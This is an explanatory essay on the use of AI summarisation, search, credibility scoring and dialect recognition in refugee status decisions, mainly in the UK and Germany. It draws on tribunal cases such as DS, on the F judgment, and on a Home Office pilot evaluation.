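# AI assistance in refugee status decisions: summaries, research and suggested questions without findings on credibility

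## How a refugee claim is decided and what makes an AI output provisional

Refugee status determination is how a state, or the United Nations refugee agency UNHCR, decides whether a person is a refugee. An official interviews the applicant, reads any documents the applicant can supply, compares the account with evidence about the country the applicant left, and writes a decision with reasons. Asylum authorities have begun to use AI systems for parts of this work. The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims in Britain, has one tool that summarises interview transcripts (Asylum Case Summarisation, or ACS) and another that finds and summarises country policy documents (Asylum Policy Search, or APS). Authorities that use such tools say that a human still decides every claim. How reassuring this is depends on what the official receives from the tool and does with it. The official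 still does nearly all the work if the tool supplies a list of page numbers, but very little if it drafts a paragraph rejecting the applicant's story.

The legal question is the same in every country that has joined the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol. Under Article 1A(2), a refugee is a person outside their country of nationality who has a well-founded fear of persecution there for reasons of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion, and who cannot, or because of that fear will not, rely on that country's protection. For a stateless person, the relevant country is the one where they used to live. The Convention does not say how to establish these facts, so each state chooses its own procedure and standard of proof. The British procedure is the example here.

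### One claim from registration to appeal

DS is an Afghan man born in 1993 whose name the courts have withheld. The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-004745* (2026) describes his refugee claim in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. He made the claim, his second, in November 2022. The Home Office had refused the first in 2017 because Italy had already given him protection, but by late 2022 Italy would no longer take him back.

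A claim begins with registration and a short screening interview. An official should ask why the applicant cannot go home, what they fear will happen there, whom they fear and why. The file therefore contains a brief account from the start, and officials can compare every later version with it.

The main interview follows. According to the Home Office's guidance *Asylum interviews*, it is meant to obtain the information that will establish, as far as possible, whether the applicant meets the requirements for protection. DS had two of these interviews in April 2024. He said that the Taliban had repeatedly demanded to use his family's house to attack a nearby American base, that they beat his father and killed his uncle when the family refused, and that they later pressed him to join them. He hid inside Afghanistan, left in 2015 or 2016, and feared that they would kill him if he returned.

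The Home Office (2023) guidance for claims lodged on or after 28 June 2022 describes oral testimony as usually the most important evidence, and often the only substantive evidence about the individual. UNHCR explains in its Handbook on refugee procedures that people who flee persecution commonly arrive with the barest necessities and often without personal documents. For his appeal, DS, for example, submitted a brief witness statement and a set of articles about Afghanistan, neither of which documents the killing of his uncle.

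Officials use country information, meaning evidence about conditions in the country of origin, to understand an applicant's account, prepare interview questions, judge particular statements and assess the risk on return. A specialist Home Office team publishes notes on particular countries and types of claim, and a caseworker can ask the team for new research if the answer is likely to be crucial and a senior colleague agrees. If research after the interview appears to contradict the applicant, the Home Office allows the official to write or telephone for an explanation, and recommends settling the matter in correspondence rather than leaving it to an appeal.

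The official refused DS's claim on 30 May 2024 on the grounds that his account of the Taliban's interest in him was internally inconsistent and lacked detail. On the separate question of whether general violence and humanitarian conditions barred his removal, the official relied on a 2018 tribunal ruling about the safety of Kabul, issued before the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

DS appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge heard him through a Pashto interpreter and dismissed the appeal in April 2025. In August 2026 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, set that decision aside, preserved none of its findings of fact and ordered a fresh hearing before a different judge. DS was left without a valid decision on his appeal three years and nine months after he made his claim.

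The whole process depends on the written reasons. The Upper Tribunal found the errors by going through the first judge's paragraphs and working out which legal question the judge was answering in each one. The reasons also matter after the decision, because a negative credibility finding follows an applicant into any later claim or appeal, as Roberts (2024), then an intern at a London refugee law clinic, points out. A mistake that enters the reasons early can therefore harm the applicant several times.

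The UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* would move asylum appeals from the First-tier Tribunal to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, whose adjudicators would decide them. In its press release *New independent appeals body to speed up removals*, the Home Office put the number of waiting immigration and asylum appeals above 150,000 and said it planned for the new body to hear its first cases from late 2027. The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons has passed it, and it now goes to the House of Lords.

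### How a decision-maker judges credibility

Credibility assessment is the judgement of whether an applicant's statements about material facts can be accepted. A material fact is one that bears on whether the applicant meets the definition of a refugee. This is narrower than judging whether the applicant is an honest person. UNHCR's Handbook advises that untrue statements are not by themselves a reason to refuse a claim, and British courts have warned judges against dismissing an appeal merely because the appellant lied.

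British decision-makers use a set of credibility indicators. In a 2017 ruling, the Upper Tribunal called the Home Office's indicators a "helpful framework", subject to important caveats (headnote reproduced in UNHCR, 2022). Four of them matter most, and all four arise in DS's case.

Internal consistency means that the applicant's statements agree with one another across the screening interview, the main interview and any written statement. DS had given inconsistent information about his age. The first judge did not hold this against the core of his claim, because DS had submitted articles explaining that many Afghans do not know their year of birth and estimate it. This innocent explanation was in the country information, not in the transcript. UNHCR advises that the examiner may need a further interview to clear up apparent contradictions.

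Consistency with other evidence covers documents, witnesses, medical reports and country information. The Home Office warns officials not to reject a supporting document simply because they already doubt the applicant, and not to reject the rest of the evidence because one document proves unreliable. A judge may not count the absence of supporting documents against an applicant unless the applicant could reasonably have obtained them.

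To judge sufficiency of detail, the decision-maker considers whether the account has the particulars one would expect from someone who lived through the events. That expectation has to fit the person, and the Home Office recognises that trauma can affect memory and make specific details hard to recount. A health assessment in immigration detention had recorded that DS had post-traumatic stress disorder and a history of psychosis, and that he took daily medication.

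Plausibility, meaning whether events could have happened as described in the country where the applicant places them, is the indicator most exposed to the decision-maker's own assumptions. DS said that the Taliban finally found him but let him go to fetch his clothes and prayer mat, and that he escaped. The first judge thought this unbelievable. She said she had considered the situation in Afghanistan at the time, but the Upper Tribunal noted that she gave no source for her knowledge of it. The Upper Tribunal overturned her decision on other grounds, so it remains open whether her view of the escape was reasonable.

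Section 8 of a 2004 Act also requires decision-makers to take account of an applicant's behaviour, such as delay in making a claim. The first judge held DS's earlier claims in Hungary and Italy against him, along with the time he spent out of contact with the authorities. The Home Office requires its officials to let applicants explain such behaviour.

Even a credible account usually has parts that nobody can prove. UNHCR says decision-makers should give applicants the benefit of the doubt, accepting the unproven parts of an account that appears credible unless there are good reasons not to. British officials apply this principle through conditions in paragraph 339L of the Immigration Rules. The applicant bears the burden of substantiating the claim, but not alone. The Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023), which covers claims made before 28 June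 2022, tells officials to work with applicants to establish the evidence, since applicants may not know what is relevant.

### Two standards of proof

For claims made since 28 June 2022, how sure the decision-maker must be depends on which question they are deciding. Section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, in *Part 2 Asylum*, sets out a two-stage test, which the Upper Tribunal breaks into five questions.

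| Stage | Question | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| One | Does the applicant have a characteristic that could cause them to fear persecution for a Convention reason, or does a persecutor attribute one to them? | Balance of probabilities |
| One | Does the applicant in fact fear such persecution? | Balance of probabilities |
| Two | Would the applicant face persecution on return because of that characteristic? | Reasonable likelihood |
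| Two | Would the applicant lack protection from it? | Reasonable likelihood |
| Two | Could the applicant relocate within the country? | Reasonable likelihood |

"Balance of probabilities" means more likely than not. "Reasonable likelihood" is a far lower standard, and a one-in-ten chance of persecution satisfies it. A decision-maker who answers no to either question at stage one does not need to go on to stage two.

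The Home Office and the Upper Tribunal disagree about how to treat the individual facts underlying these questions. The Home Office's 2023 guidance tells officials to accept at stage one only those material elements of the claim that meet the balance of probabilities, after applying the benefit of the doubt. On that reading, each fact must meet the standard separately. The Upper Tribunal says that only the two stage-one questions must meet the higher standard, and that the decision-maker must answer them by weighing all the evidence together, including facts that remain in doubt. It also found support for its view in another passage of the same guidance, so officials have conflicting instructions. The Home Office's representative accepted at the hearing that the guidance is only the ministry's view of the law, which favours the tribunal's reading. The tribunal's website lists the decision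 as unreported, which ordinarily limits its use as a precedent, although the chamber's President sat on the case and the panel wrote its ruling as guidance.

The tribunal's approach goes back to *Karanakaran*, a 2000 Court of Appeal judgment. The court distinguished four kinds of evidence: what the decision-maker is certain about, what is probably true, what deserves some credence though it is not probably true, and what deserves none. The decision-maker may discard only the last kind before the final assessment. Lord Justice Sedley described the facts as "signposts on the road to a conclusion on the issues".

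Testing each fact separately against a cut-off can discard a strong case whose individual facts are uncertain. Suppose an applicant describes three separate threats, any one of which would show that a militia is looking for him, and the decision-maker thinks each has a 40 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. If each threat must pass the 50 per cent mark alone, the decision-maker rejects all three. Yet the chance that at least one happened is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. This example is simplified, since judges do not calculate like this and real events are seldom independent (a person who invents one threat may well invent three).

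Even judges can get this wrong. In *UI-2026-003170 & UI-2026-003171*, another 2026 appeal to the Upper Tribunal, the first judge had applied the balance of probabilities to the entire claim, and the Home Office conceded that this was an error.

A refused refugee claim also leads to a second assessment under the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids removal to a real risk of death, torture or inhuman treatment. For this assessment, the decision-maker has to reconsider all the material facts under the lower standard of proof. The same sentence in a transcript may therefore count differently in the two assessments within one decision letter. Business Standard reported in *UK passes Immigration Bill* that the new Bill would bring refugee status and humanitarian protection under a single definition of a protection claim, though this need not mean a single standard of proof.

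An AI tool that sorted DS's statements into "accepted" and "not accepted" would apply a fact-by-fact cut-off that the Upper Tribunal has rejected. An official who carried those labels over into the human rights assessment would repeat the first judge's error.

### What a language model does

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting likely continuations of the text it is given. During training, its developers run it on a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word or part of a word. When given an interview transcript and an instruction to summarise it, the model computes how probable each possible next fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The transcript strongly affects these probabilities, which is why a summary can be accurate. But the basic procedure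 has no step that checks a finished sentence against the transcript, and an inaccurate sentence reads as fluently as an accurate one.

Retrieval, by contrast, returns existing passages from stored documents. A search system can miss the best passage or rank an outdated one first, but the reader can open what it returns and see who wrote it and when. In many current tools, a search system finds passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. The user then reads generated text, even when links to the passages appear beside it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, stresses this about both Home Office tools, ACS and APS. It says that they create new text for the decision-maker to consider, rather than only organising the existing source material as an index would, and warns that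 crucial information may be lost as a result.

A fabricated output, often called a "hallucination", is generated text that states something the source material does not contain, such as a date nobody gave or a report that does not exist. According to the Upper Tribunal, DS dated the first Taliban demands to 2002–2003, or 2008. A summary that gave the date as 2005 would contain a fabrication, but a summary can also be wrong without one. If it gave only 2008, it would report a date he did mention but hide his uncertainty. An official who then found 2003 in another document might see a contradiction, even though the uncertainty had been on the record all along. This error is harder to catch than a fabrication because a quick search of the transcript for "2008" would seem to confirm the summary.

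### Three conditions for a provisional output

Some AI outputs send the decision-maker back to the evidence and settle nothing themselves. The term for them here is provisional outputs, and an output counts as provisional if it meets three conditions:

1. It points to identifiable source material.
2. The decision-maker can discard it without leaving a gap in the reasons.
3. It has no weight of its own, either as evidence or as a finding.

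This is the working definition of this reference. It comes from no statute or judgment, and a lawyer could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

The first condition requires a pointer that a reader can follow, such as a numbered answer in the interview, a page of a document or a paragraph of a country report. "See interview record" is too vague. A precise pointer lets a reader catch many fabrications, but only if they follow it.

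A reader can apply the second condition by removing the AI output, along with anything in the decision letter that rests only on it, and reading what remains. The official in DS's case called his account internally inconsistent. If the letter identifies the two answers that conflict and explains why the conflict matters, the finding doesn't depend on the summary, even if the summary first drew attention to them. But if the official knows of the inconsistency only from the summary, removing it leaves the finding without support.

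The third condition is compatible with *Karanakaran*, which requires decision-makers to give everything capable of bearing on the case the weight due to it. It could be objected that this includes an AI output on the file, but the output adds nothing to the underlying statements, which do bear on the case. An official who already doubts two of DS's answers because they appear to differ has no further reason for doubt when the AI flags the apparent difference. The same applies in the applicant's favour, since a summary that repeats his account does not corroborate it.

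Two of these conditions depend on how people use an output as well as on what it contains. The same summary may be provisional for an official who has read the transcript and decisive for one who has not. The test in the second condition catches reasons that depend on an AI output, but it can miss evidence that the output left out. Suppose a summary of DS's file omitted his psychiatric history and the official, relying on the summary, held his vague answers against him. The letter would still look complete with the summary crossed out, because the history was never in it. Only someone who reads the source material will find the omission.

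### From index to credibility score

The possible outputs can be put in order by how near they come to a finding, meaning a conclusion on a fact or on credibility that forms part of the decision:

- An index lists where names, dates and topics occur in the file.
- A search result is an existing passage, reproduced unaltered with its source.
- A summary is new text that condenses the source material, and therefore selects from it.
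- A question is a suggestion of something to ask the applicant, whose answer remains open.
- A flag is a notice that something may need attention, such as two dates that appear to differ.
- Draft reasons are text in the form of a decision, accepting or rejecting material facts.
- A credibility score is a number or grade for how believable the applicant or the account is.

The order ranks outputs by how close they are to a finding, not by how much harm a mistake could do. A flag is closer to a finding than a summary is, but a mistaken flag may do less harm because it directs the official to two places in the transcript where the mistake is visible. An omission from a summary gives the official no such prompt to check the transcript. Questions can also be hard to distinguish from flags. "When did the Taliban first come to the house?" is a question, but "Why did you change the date?" assumes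 that the applicant changed it.

Draft reasons can meet the first condition if every sentence cites the file. They have difficulty meeting the second, because an official who discards them has no reasons until he or she writes some. A credibility score fails both conditions, since no line in a transcript corresponds to a score of 0.4 and an official can use the score only by giving it weight. Even if 0.4 were read as a probability, it would fall below the standard at stage one and meet the standard at stage two. It would also be the probability of the wrong thing, because none of the five questions in section 32 is about how believable the applicant is overall.

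## Why credibility findings are left to a human decision-maker

A credibility score is a finding, so it cannot be a provisional output. An authority could accept this and still argue that software would make the finding better than an official does. *Intelligent Borders* (Amoroso, 2024) reports that IBM announced in 2015 that it had technology to separate genuine refugees from impostors. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?* (Kinchin and Mougouei, 2022) describes iBorderCtrl, which Hungary, Latvia and Greece tested between 2016 and 2019. An on-screen avatar questioned travellers, software analysed small movements of their faces, and a border guard received a truthfulness score out of 100. Another project came closer to the refugee decision itself, using a neural network on about 15,500 Danish asylum cases to judge whether the applicant's information was credible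 enough for refugee status.

Amoroso knew of no automated credibility system in use in refugee status determination. Some arguments for keeping such systems out are considerably stronger than others.

### What a model learns from past decisions

Most predictive models of this kind learn from labelled examples. Developers give the model past cases marked "granted" or "refused", adjust it until its outputs match the marks as closely as possible, and then run it on new cases. This works for spam email because a person can look at a message and say whether it is spam. Refugee decisions cannot be checked this way, because an authority seldom learns what happened to an applicant it sent back, and nobody finds out what would have happened to an applicant who was allowed to stay. Kinchin and Mougouei argue that the outcomes of earlier refugee cases cannot serve as "ground truth", the computer science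 term for independently verified answers.

A model that predicts nine out of ten decisions correctly has learned what officials tend to believe. The data don't record whether the applicants told the truth. For example, a model trained in 2025 would have learned from the refusal of DS's claim that accounts like his are false. The Upper Tribunal has since set the appeal decision aside without finding that he told the truth, so his claim should now be left unlabelled.

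A developer could keep only the decisions that were upheld on appeal. This would remove some errors, but the appeal judge did not witness the events in Afghanistan either, and a refusal that nobody appealed may also be wrong.

The inputs can have the same defect as the labels. In *The Human in the Feedback Loop*, Kinchin (2024) examines the case characteristics that researchers have fed into such models. One Danish project recorded each applicant's nationality, gender, religion and year of entry, and whether the file identified discrepancies. That last item is an official's judgement, so the model uses one official's doubts to predict another's. The project also recorded whether the applicant had sought asylum elsewhere first, which the Refugee Convention does not make a ground for refusal. Kinchin warns that if officials later used the model for guidance, such characteristics would become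 substitutes for the legal test.

Predictions based on past decisions can also lead to more of the same decisions. The Home Office once used a tool to sort visa applications by risk, and applicants of certain nationalities received higher scores and closer scrutiny. Campaigners argued that earlier refusals of those nationalities raised the scores, and that higher scores led to more refusals. The Home Office abandoned the tool in 2020.

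None of this applies directly to a general-purpose large language model, which has not been trained specifically on asylum outcomes. An official could paste a transcript into one and ask how believable it is, but there would still be no ground truth against which to score the answer. *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), an essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, denies that any ground truth exists in this field, yet asks for "independent validation against legally relevant outcomes". Researchers could validate a search tool or a summary in that way, but hardly a credibility score.

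### Fear, and harm that has not happened

The refugee definition requires a "well-founded fear". Courts and UNHCR usually read this to mean that the applicant must actually be afraid and that the circumstances must justify the fear. A developer cannot observe and record whether either condition is met.

Kinchin and Mougouei would abolish the first requirement, subjective fear. They argue that it burdens applicants and serves no protective purpose, since a person in real danger can be refused because an official does not think they are afraid. They cite a Canadian court that doubted whether the refugee definition could exclude "brave or simply stupid persons" who face the same danger as everyone else. Under their proposal, decision-makers would assess only objective risk, and AI would help by searching large amounts of country information, finding patterns in it and corroborating what applicants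 say. They point out that states already disregard individual fear when they recognise whole groups during a mass influx.

The proposal has much merit as law reform, but decision-makers would still have to assess credibility. In Britain, Parliament would first have to amend section 32, because one of its five questions concerns the applicant's actual fear. Even then, the objective risk to DS would depend on whether the Taliban killed his uncle and tried to recruit him, and no database of country reports contains that information. Kinchin and Mougouei accept that algorithms will be less effective at assessing a claimant's own experiences than general risk. They also warn that the automated corroboration they recommend may lead officials to expect confirmation of every account, including those that deserve belief without it.

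Amoroso wants to keep subjective fear as part of the assessment because he thinks it helps applicants. Where the evidence is patchy, an official who sees that a person is afraid may infer a danger that the documents do not show. He thinks software meant to recognise emotions cannot replace that judgement, because it would need more examples than anyone could collect to learn how people from different cultures, with different histories, express fear. He concludes that the assessment needs human contact.

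His case against emotion recognition is stronger than his case for human intuition. Kinchin and Mougouei report a test in which one commercial face-analysis service rated black basketball players as angrier than others regardless of how much they smiled, and a second rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. But they also collect evidence that people misread one another. A Western official may mistake a lowered gaze meant as respect for a sign of lying, and trauma survivors may pause for a long time or laugh nervously. An official cannot reliably detect fear by looking an applicant in the eye, but can ask why the applicant laughed.

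Refugee law protects people from harm that may never occur, including people whom nobody has yet harmed. Because training data only describes the past, a model built on other people's persecution gives past persecution more weight than the law does. The low standard of proof adds to this problem. According to Verfassungsblog, current AI is good at identifying risks across large datasets, such as financial portfolios, but much worse at judging an individual outcome where a low probability is enough.

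If researchers traced 100 people returned in circumstances like those of DS and found that 10 had suffered persecution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 6 to 17 per cent. That range is too wide to establish whether the risk reaches one in ten, and real data would be far sparser. Human decision-makers also lack these figures, but they do not claim to have calculated the risk.

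### Comparing explanations of one account

Kinchin makes the more theoretical objection that refugee decisions rely on abductive reasoning, in which the decision-maker starts from some observations, considers the possible explanations and accepts the best one in light of everything else that is known. By contrast, a model's learning from labelled examples is roughly inductive, because it finds patterns in known cases and turns them into a general rule.

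The uncertainty about DS's age is a small example. He might have lied, he might not have known when he was born, or someone might have converted a date wrongly between calendars. The first judge accepted that he didn't know, whereas a model that had found a correlation between inconsistent ages and refusals would have counted the inconsistency against him.

Such correlations are poor evidence because honest people contradict themselves. Kinchin and Mougouei describe a study in which researchers interviewed refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice. Discrepancies, mostly in peripheral details, were common even where there was no foreseeable reason for them. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group and later that the police had "badly beaten" them. A model trained mostly on cases from a few large groups may also do badly on unusual claims, such as that of a member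 of a persecuted family from a region otherwise at peace.

Kinchin draws here on the legal scholar Hilary Evans Cameron, who points out that officials often have their own explanation in mind, usually that the applicant is an economic migrant who is lying. Because no opposing party puts this theory forward, nobody tests it. Evans Cameron would have decision-makers ask how clearly the leading explanation is better than the alternatives, how convincing it is on its own, how thoroughly they looked for other explanations, whether they could gather more evidence, and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

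Amoroso confusingly calls AI's own reasoning abductive. He means that it moves from uncertain premises to uncertain conclusions, which is true of many kinds of inference. Kinchin means comparing rival explanations, which a classifier trained on outcomes does not do.

Her objection has less force against large language models. She says that generative AI changes nothing, because AI produces correlations and does not reason in the legal sense. Whether or not this counts as reasoning, a language model asked why an Afghan applicant might give two birth years can list several innocent explanations, including some that a tired official would miss. Such a list is useful before an interview, but it does not tell the official which explanation is true of DS. An argument based on what machines cannot do may stop holding as they improve, but a better model will not remove the lack of ground truth.

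### Someone to answer for the finding

Even if a machine could judge credibility accurately, a person would still have to give reasons for the finding and be answerable for them, because the finding can send someone back to danger.

Kinchin and Mougouei explain this partly in terms of self-reflection. Human decision-makers can question their own assumptions, even if they often do not, whereas an algorithm embeds the assumptions in its training data. This comparison is generous to humans in practice, because an applicant gains nothing from a capacity that officials do not use, and a language model can readily generate a critique of its own answer.

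The stronger argument for leaving credibility findings to a human is institutional. Written reasons allowed the Upper Tribunal to find the legal error in DS's case, and an authority can retrain an official who keeps making the same mistake. A language model can also produce reasons, but its explanation may not describe the computation behind a score, and the model bears no responsibility for either. Human reasons are often rationalisations too, but a judge who signs them commits to defending the decision on those grounds, and the decision may be overturned if the grounds are unsound.

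Verfassungsblog similarly argues that responsibility must remain with the migration authorities, and that applicants must be given meaningful reasons and have effective remedies. Under this standard, a machine can help with the work, but a person who knows the evidence must reach the finding rather than just sign off on a machine's score.

### Human adjudicators also disagree

This may seem complacent to an applicant whose result depends on the judge. Scholars have called asylum adjudication "refugee roulette", and Kinchin summarises several studies that show why.

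Chen and Eagel analysed more than 500,000 US asylum hearing decisions made over 32 years. They gave their model facts about the case, such as nationality and the date of the hearing, and facts that should not matter, such as the judge's gender, the weather and the news. The model correctly predicted 82 per cent of outcomes. That figure does not show how much the irrelevant facts contributed, and nationality can legitimately affect a claim. Dunn and colleagues predicted outcomes when a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. The most predictable judges tended to hold fewer hearing sessions before deciding, which raised the possibility that they were making snap or predetermined judgments.

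In France, a project called SupraLegem used machine learning to compare judges who handled appeals against expulsion. Some appeared more likely than others to reject appeals. The courts distributed cases randomly, so it is unlikely that the harsher judges simply had weaker cases. France later banned this use of machine learning.

These studies measure outcomes, and credibility findings may explain only part of the variation. Still, the studies make it hard to defend human judgement as reliable. An advocate of machine findings can argue that software would at least treat identical files the same way.

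A single model might make credibility findings more consistent, but consistent findings can still be wrong. If some judges wrongly treat a late disclosure of rape as a sign of lying, applicants before other judges escape the mistake, and an appeal may correct it. A single model that had absorbed the same assumption would apply it to everyone. Advocates of automated findings can fairly reply that one model is easier to inspect and repair than several hundred judges. Testers can change one detail in a file, such as the applicant's gender, and see whether the output changes. This can expose some arbitrary behaviour without testers knowing which applicants are truthful, but it cannot show that the remaining outputs are right. Nor is every change in output a fault, because in refugee law gender or religion may be the reason for the persecution.

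The evidence on variation therefore supports checking human decisions more closely, and software can help with that. Verfassungsblog suggests alerting officials when their refusals differ sharply from the average pattern, or showing them an explanation for each possible outcome before they choose. The Dutch immigration service already has a modest, related tool that finds earlier cases with similar text but does not predict the result. An official who uses it to find that a colleague decided a similar case differently can ask why.

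Such checks have their own problems. An alert after five refusals might push an official to grant the sixth claim for no good reason. Researchers in Gothenburg tried to build a system that would warn officials when a case resembled earlier ones prone to gender discrimination. The attempt failed because they had to rely on the Migration Agency's own explanations to select and interpret the data they meant to use to scrutinise the agency.

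### The psychologist's report in F

In *F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal* (2018), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on an outside assessment of whether an asylum applicant was telling the truth. The assessment came from a psychologist rather than an AI system. F, a Nigerian man, applied for asylum in Hungary in April 2015, saying he feared persecution because he was gay. The Hungarian asylum office found no fundamental contradiction in his statements but refused him, relying on the psychologist's report.

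The psychologist had examined F's personality and given him projective tests, in which the examiner interprets a person's responses to open-ended material. F had to draw a person in the rain, for example, and take the Rorschach inkblot test. The psychologist reported that it was not possible to confirm what F said about his sexual orientation. The asylum office treated this lack of confirmation as a reason to disbelieve him.

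F went to court, and the Hungarian judges asked a forensic institute about the methods. The institute replied that the methods were appropriate and could indicate a person's sexual orientation when combined with suitable exploration. The judges considered themselves bound by this opinion too. They then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such reports.

The Court did not rule out all use of experts, who might, for instance, describe how people of a particular sexual orientation live in the country of origin. It also noted that an applicant's actual orientation does not always matter, because a person whom the persecutors believe to be gay may be a refugee even if they are wrong. But according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU* case summary, authorities and courts must not base their decision solely on an expert's conclusions about an applicant's statements on sexual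 orientation, and are not bound by those conclusions. The Court prohibited any use of reports based on projective tests to assess whether such statements are true.

The rule against sole reliance fits the EU directives that the Court quoted, which make a designated authority responsible for examining each application and require an individual assessment of the applicant's statements, documents and circumstances. An authority that merely adopts a psychologist's conclusion has not made that assessment, and a court that considers itself bound by such a conclusion cannot properly review the authority's decision. The prohibition also rests on the right to private life and on doubts about the method. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) called the report's reliability "at best, only limited" and questioned its usefulness, particularly where the applicant's statements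 were not contradictory.

How far this applies to AI is arguable, since the Court was not considering software. The prohibition applies least, because it concerned an intrusive and unreliable test of something intimate. That makes it a close precedent for software that infers sexual orientation or emotions from a face, but not for a transcript summary. The rule against sole reliance should apply more broadly. If an authority may not hand its assessment to a qualified psychologist, who can explain the method and answer questions about it, it is hard to see why it could hand the assessment to a program that can do neither reliably. A government might call the software an internal working tool rather than an expert, but that would be a poor reason to give its output more authority than an expert's.

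The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an official who doubts an applicant because of an AI output can usually find a second reason, such as a vague answer that would otherwise have seemed harmless. The letter then cites two reasons, and the decision appears to comply. A stricter test is to cross out the output and check whether what remains supports the decision. Very little would have remained in F's case, on the Court's account of the facts.

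### Germany's dialect recognition software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses software that can directly affect whether an official believes an applicant. In June 2026, Verfassungsblog described this software, the Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS), as part of the asylum procedure.

The agency's instructions to staff, published by FragDenStaat as *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, explain when officials may use the software. Applicants who have no valid passport, or whose stated origin or documents raise doubts, may have to give a speech sample by telephone when registering their claim. The software compares the sample with a database of recordings and a language model, assigns it to a language or dialect, and generates a report. According to the instructions, this can help verify or disprove the country of origin. In a reply to the Bundestag (2022),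 the government reported 9,923 uses in 2020, 15,052 in 2021 and 7,808 in the first half of 2022.

The argument about ground truth is weaker for dialect recognition software, because developers can record speakers whose origin they know and measure how often the software places them correctly. The difficulty lies in inferring a person's country from their dialect, and then their credibility from that country. Dialects cross borders, and people grow up in exile or in families that speak a minority language. Members of parliament argued in kleineAnfragen's *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* that speakers of minority languages and people who had lived in other language regions risked unequal treatment, even if the result was only one factor in the decision.

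An official could not tell from a single accuracy figure how likely a mismatch is to indicate a false claim. Suppose that 1,000 applicants give speech samples and 950 of them have stated their origin truthfully. If the software flags a mismatch for 10 per cent of the truthful applicants and 80 per cent of the others, it will produce 95 false mismatches and 40 correct ones, so about 70 per cent of the people flagged will have told the truth. These numbers are invented. Before treating a real mismatch as evidence, an official would need to know the software's error rate for the particular dialect and how common false claims are among the people tested.

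Verfassungsblog says it has become ever harder for outsiders to learn about these systems, which leaves the people affected unsure of the implications and makes it difficult to challenge the systems' use. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025), a press report on the agency's digital tools, including dialect recognition, calls them expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful. In 2023, Germany's Federal Administrative Court struck down the regular extraction of data from asylum seekers' phones, but that ruling concerned a different tool.

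DIAS is meant to supply evidence for or against what the applicant has said, not a provisional output, and an official who does not speak the language cannot check the result by listening to the recording. It is more like the psychologist's report in F than an index or a summary, and officials could likewise come to treat "could not confirm" as "not credible". BAMF could use a mismatch more cautiously, as a reason for the interviewer to ask where the applicant grew up, who raised them and what they spoke at home. The answers would be evidence that the official could weigh and the applicant could contest, and the decision would not need to cite the software's result as a ground for disbelief.

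## Summaries of asylum interviews

An official could in principle check a summary of an asylum interview line by line against the transcript, which isn't possible with a dialect report. It is less certain that officials do so, because the Home Office introduced Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) to reduce the time they spend on transcripts.

### From transcript to summary

The Home Office usually records audio of the interview and has it typed up. The Open Rights Group understands that the Home Office is also gradually introducing transcription software. ACS works from the written transcript, so a mistake by an interpreter, a typist or the software can be repeated in the summary.

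ACS sends the transcript to a large language model with a standing prompt to summarise the interview, and the model writes a short summary document. A second run on the same transcript could produce a different summary, since language models can respond differently to the same request. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a separate Open Rights Group page names GPT-4 and adds that it runs on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry platform.

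Officials read the summary to learn about a case or to refresh their memory of it. It may be an official's first contact with the applicant's account, because the person who decides a claim need not have conducted the interview. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide. Alsherif and Deen object that officials do not have to check the AI output against the source material. Both statements can be true, since an official can read a summary and then a 50-page transcript without comparing the two.

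The prompt is the most important thing the Home Office has withheld. An instruction to set out the basis of the claim would produce a different document from an instruction to list the main events with their dates, and the second could lead the model to add exact dates that the applicant never gave. The Home Office refused to release the prompt because it feared cyber security risks and abuse of the system. The lawyers who advised the Open Rights Group could not see how disclosure would cause either problem. An applicant who knew the prompt might conceivably word an answer to steer the model, but the odd wording would appear in the transcript, which the official is supposed to read. In any case, the Home Office could show the prompt to an independent auditor without publishing it.

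Alsherif and Deen also found no published operating procedure for officials who use the tool. The Home Office has released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments. In April 2026 Norris said the ministry intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both of its asylum tools were in operation.

### The 2024 pilot

The published figures on time and user opinion come from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Home Office tried ACS in two decision-making units over two eight-week periods. In May and June 2024, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both periods, officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

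Technical specialists reviewed every summary before an official saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office has not explained what the errors were, how serious they were or how the specialists measured accuracy. The 9 per cent could include errors as different as a wrong postcode and a missing account of torture. The screening also affects all the pilot's other findings, because officials judged the tool without seeing the summaries that the specialists had removed.

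Officials who had a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. The Home Office relied on times that officials logged themselves and chose units because they were available, so the figure is only a rough guide to what other units would save.

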